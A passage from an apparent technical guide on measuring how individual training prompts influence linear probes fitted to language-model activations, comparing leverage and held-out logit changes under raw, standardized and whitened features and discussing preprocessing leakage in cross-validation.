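With 500 prompts and 4,096 features, this means solving a system with 500 rows instead of 4,097. Setting every w_i to 1 gives the least-squares version.

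4. **Combine leverage with residuals.** Deleting prompt i changes the logit of a held-out prompt t by approximately

   −x_tᵀA⁻¹x_i (y_i − p_i)/(1 − h_i),

   where both activations include a 1 for the intercept. Score each fitting prompt by the root mean square of this change over the held-out prompts. List h_i and h_i/w_i next to the score, because a confident prompt can have a low score now and still do damage if its label is wrong.

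5. **Compare the rankings.** Use a rank correlation over all prompts and the overlap between the top k prompts in each pipeline.

6. **Refit without the leading prompts.** Remove each one in turn, then remove groups of similar prompts together. Estimate the preprocessing and λ again every time. As a control, remove the same number of randomly chosen prompts with the same labels.

7. **Read the prompts.** Correct wrong labels and look for shared features such as a trailing newline. If the prompts are valid, collecting more like them is usually better than deleting them.

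Removing groups in step 6 matters because one prompt can mask another's influence. In the plant data, Ogueda and Osorio measured the determinant of the coefficients' covariance matrix, which summarizes how uncertain the coefficients are as a group. It rose by 44% when they deleted observation 30, by 910% when they deleted observation 29, and by 1,903% when they deleted both. Traditional diagnostics had missed observation 30, although it had a substantial effect once observation 29 was removed.

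Removing any 20 of 500 prompts will change a probe a little, and the random control shows how much of the change comes from having fewer prompts. The 20 leading prompts dominate only if removing them changes the held-out logits much more than removing 20 random ones does.

### What the ranking comparison can reveal

The ten wooden beams are few enough to compare in full. Ridge least squares with λ = 1 on the recorded features has 0.91 effective degrees of freedom beyond the intercept. The standardized features need λ ≈ 9.7 to match this, and the whitened ones λ ≈ 12. The three beams with the highest leverage are then, in order:

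- 1, 3 and 5 on the recorded features
- 3, 4 and 9 on the standardized features
- 4, 1 and 3 on the whitened features

| Comparison | Rank correlation over all ten beams | Shared beams in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded and standardized | 0.67 | 1 |
| Recorded and whitened | 0.75 | 2 |
| Standardized and whitened | 0.94 | 2 |

Standardizing and whitening disagree about which beam has the highest leverage, even though their rankings have a rank correlation of 0.94. The correlation counts agreement among the low-ranking beams as much as agreement at the top. An auditor who can re-read only 20 of 500 prompts should therefore give more weight to the overlap between the two top-20 lists. If the rankings were unrelated, those lists would share 0.8 prompts on average.

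After exact whitening with at least as many features as prompts, every prompt has the same leverage in least squares. Both measures are then useless for comparing leverages, because any ranking the software prints comes from rounding error.

The comparison in step 5 should cover the scores from step 4 as well as the leverages, because two pipelines can give the same leverages but different influence. Walker's *Influence Diagnostics for a Class of Biased Estimators in Regression* shows that an observation's residual and leverage both depend on how much of each principal component the fit uses.

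### Why influence should be measured in held-out logits

The change in the probe's output is a better measure of influence than the length of the change in its weights, because only the length depends on the coordinates.

The next table shows the effect of separately deleting the earlier prompts A and B, excluding the change in the intercept. The probes are fitted by least squares with matched effective degrees of freedom, and we assume each prompt has a left-out error of 1. The typical score change is the root mean square change over held-out prompts whose features have the same variances as in the fitting set.

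| Probe | Measure | Deleting A | Deleting B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw, λ = 100 | Length of change in raw weights | 0.003 | 0.020 |
| Raw, λ = 100 | Typical score change | 0.030 | 0.020 |
| Standardized, λ = 34 | Length of change in raw weights | 0.002 | 0.030 |
| Standardized, λ = 34 | Typical score change | 0.022 | 0.030 |

B has far more influence than A on both probes if we measure influence by the length of the weight change. If we measure it by the change in scores instead, A has more influence on the raw probe and B has more on the standardized one. A's effect on the raw weights looks small because it involves a feature with large values, where a small change in weight changes the score a lot.

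Cook's distance is also a scaled squared change in the fitted values (course notes, Dalhousie University), so it avoids this problem. However, it covers only the prompts used for fitting, including the deleted one. If a ridge probe has no intercept and its activations are all at right angles to each other, deleting a prompt changes only that prompt's fitted value. Its Cook's distance could then be large even if the deletion hardly affects new prompts. Something close to this can happen with thousands of features and a few hundred prompts.

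Pipelines can also differ in the scale of their logits. A lightly penalized probe may have logits of ±10 and a heavily penalized one ±1, so a change of 0.5 is relatively larger for the second. Dividing each probe's logit changes by the standard deviation of its held-out logits makes them comparable across pipelines.

Weight changes matter when the team wants to use the probe's direction for steering. The team should then convert the weights to the raw activation coordinates in which it will add the vector, and measure the angle between the directions before and after deletion.

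### Influence through the preprocessing

The deletion formula assumes that the features stay fixed when a prompt is deleted. If the means, standard deviations or whitening map come from the fitting prompts, deleting a prompt changes those too. This doesn't affect the predictions of a probe fitted without a penalty, provided the maps stay invertible. When the probe has a penalty, a prompt can also affect the predictions through the preprocessing, even if its residual is zero.

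For standardizing, the size of the effect follows from how a variance changes on deletion. If prompt i has a z-score of z_ij on feature j, deleting it multiplies the feature's variance by

(n/(n − 1)) · (1 − z_ij²/(n − 1)).

The equivalent penalty on the squared raw weight, λσ_j², changes by the same factor. With 500 prompts, deleting one with a z-score of 10 on a feature lowers that feature's penalty by about 20%. The remaining prompts that stand out on the feature then gain leverage.

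The effect is much larger in the five-prompt example, where deleting prompt 5 reduces the feature's standard deviation from 3.16 to 1.12. The next table gives the slope, in raw units, of a least-squares ridge probe fitted on the standardized feature with λ = 5.

| Labels | All five prompts | Prompt 5 deleted, old scaling | Prompt 5 deleted, new scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.050 | 0.009 | 0.044 |
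| B: 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.040 | −0.009 | −0.044 |

Keeping the old scaling exaggerates prompt 5's influence under labels A and understates it under labels B. The old scaling keeps the penalty as strong as it was with prompt 5 included, which shrinks the slope for the other four prompts almost to zero. Recomputing the scaling reduces the penalty's strength to one eighth.

The leave-one-out formula has the same limitation because it is exact only for the ridge step, not for the whole pipeline. Under labels A, it gives an error of 0.68 on prompt 5, but standardizing and refitting without that prompt gives 0.42.

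Whitening adds a similar effect along combinations of features. The variance formula still applies along the direction of prompt i's whitened activation, with the squared length of that activation in place of z_ij². When there are at least as many features as prompts and the activations are in general position, that squared length is n − 1 for every prompt, so the factor in the formula is zero. Deleting any prompt and whitening again therefore removes one direction from the whitened data.

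Held-out prompts can also have this kind of influence if a team scales or whitens all its data before splitting it. *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* (Moscovich and Rosset, 2019) reviewed 20 papers in *Science* that used cross-validated prediction and found that seven preprocessed the whole data set first. Many people consider this safe when the preprocessing doesn't use labels, and the paper quotes a standard textbook that says so.

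They show that preprocessing with all the data, including the held-out part, can bias the estimated error. In one simulation, they rescaled five features using all the data and then fitted a lasso to the training part. The validation error was higher than the true error at every training size. A held-out point with a large value on a feature raises that feature's estimated standard deviation, which makes the lasso shrink the feature's raw weight more. The extra shrinkage affects the prediction for that point most, because its value is large.

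With 10,000 features, the validation error was not always the higher of the two. The direction of the bias depends on the details. In the paper's examples, the bias vanishes as the number of samples grows while the number of features stays fixed. Probes trained on a few hundred prompts with thousands of features are far from that limit.

Moscovich and Rosset recommend treating preprocessing as part of the fit. For every split, this means estimating the preprocessing from the training prompts, fitting the probe to the transformed training prompts, and applying the same transformation to the held-out ones. scikit-learn's pipeline module does this automatically. Moscovich and Rosset warn that some other tools make it harder. For example, the guide to LIBSVM, a widely used classification package, recommends scaling the whole data set before cross-validation.

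An auditor can separate the two routes of influence by refitting the probe twice after each deletion at the same λ, once with the old preprocessing and once with preprocessing recomputed on the remaining data. A third refit that also retunes λ shows how the deletion changes the probe the team would deploy.

### Which prompts each choice favours

The table assumes a ridge penalty heavy enough to matter.

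| Preprocessing | Prompts with high leverage | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | Those far from the mean along high-variance directions | Changing a feature's units can reorder the prompts |
| Standardizing | Those slightly unusual on many features, or the only one to differ on a near-constant feature | Near-constant features can give one prompt a leverage close to 1 |
| Exact whitening, more prompts than features | Those unusual in any direction, however low its variance | Noise directions count as much as useful ones |
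| Exact whitening, at least as many features as prompts | None, because all leverages are equal in least squares | The probe can fit every prompt separately, so leverage reveals nothing |
| Whitening with a constant ε | Those unusual along directions whose variance is well above ε | The ranking depends on ε and on the units of the features |
| Keeping the top principal components | Those unusual within the kept directions | Prompts unusual only in the dropped directions go unnoticed |
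| Unit length, RMSNorm or LayerNorm | Those pointing in rare directions | It magnifies noise in very short activations and discards length, which may carry the label |
| Centring, then unit length | Those in rare directions from the mean activation | It hides how far each prompt was from the mean |
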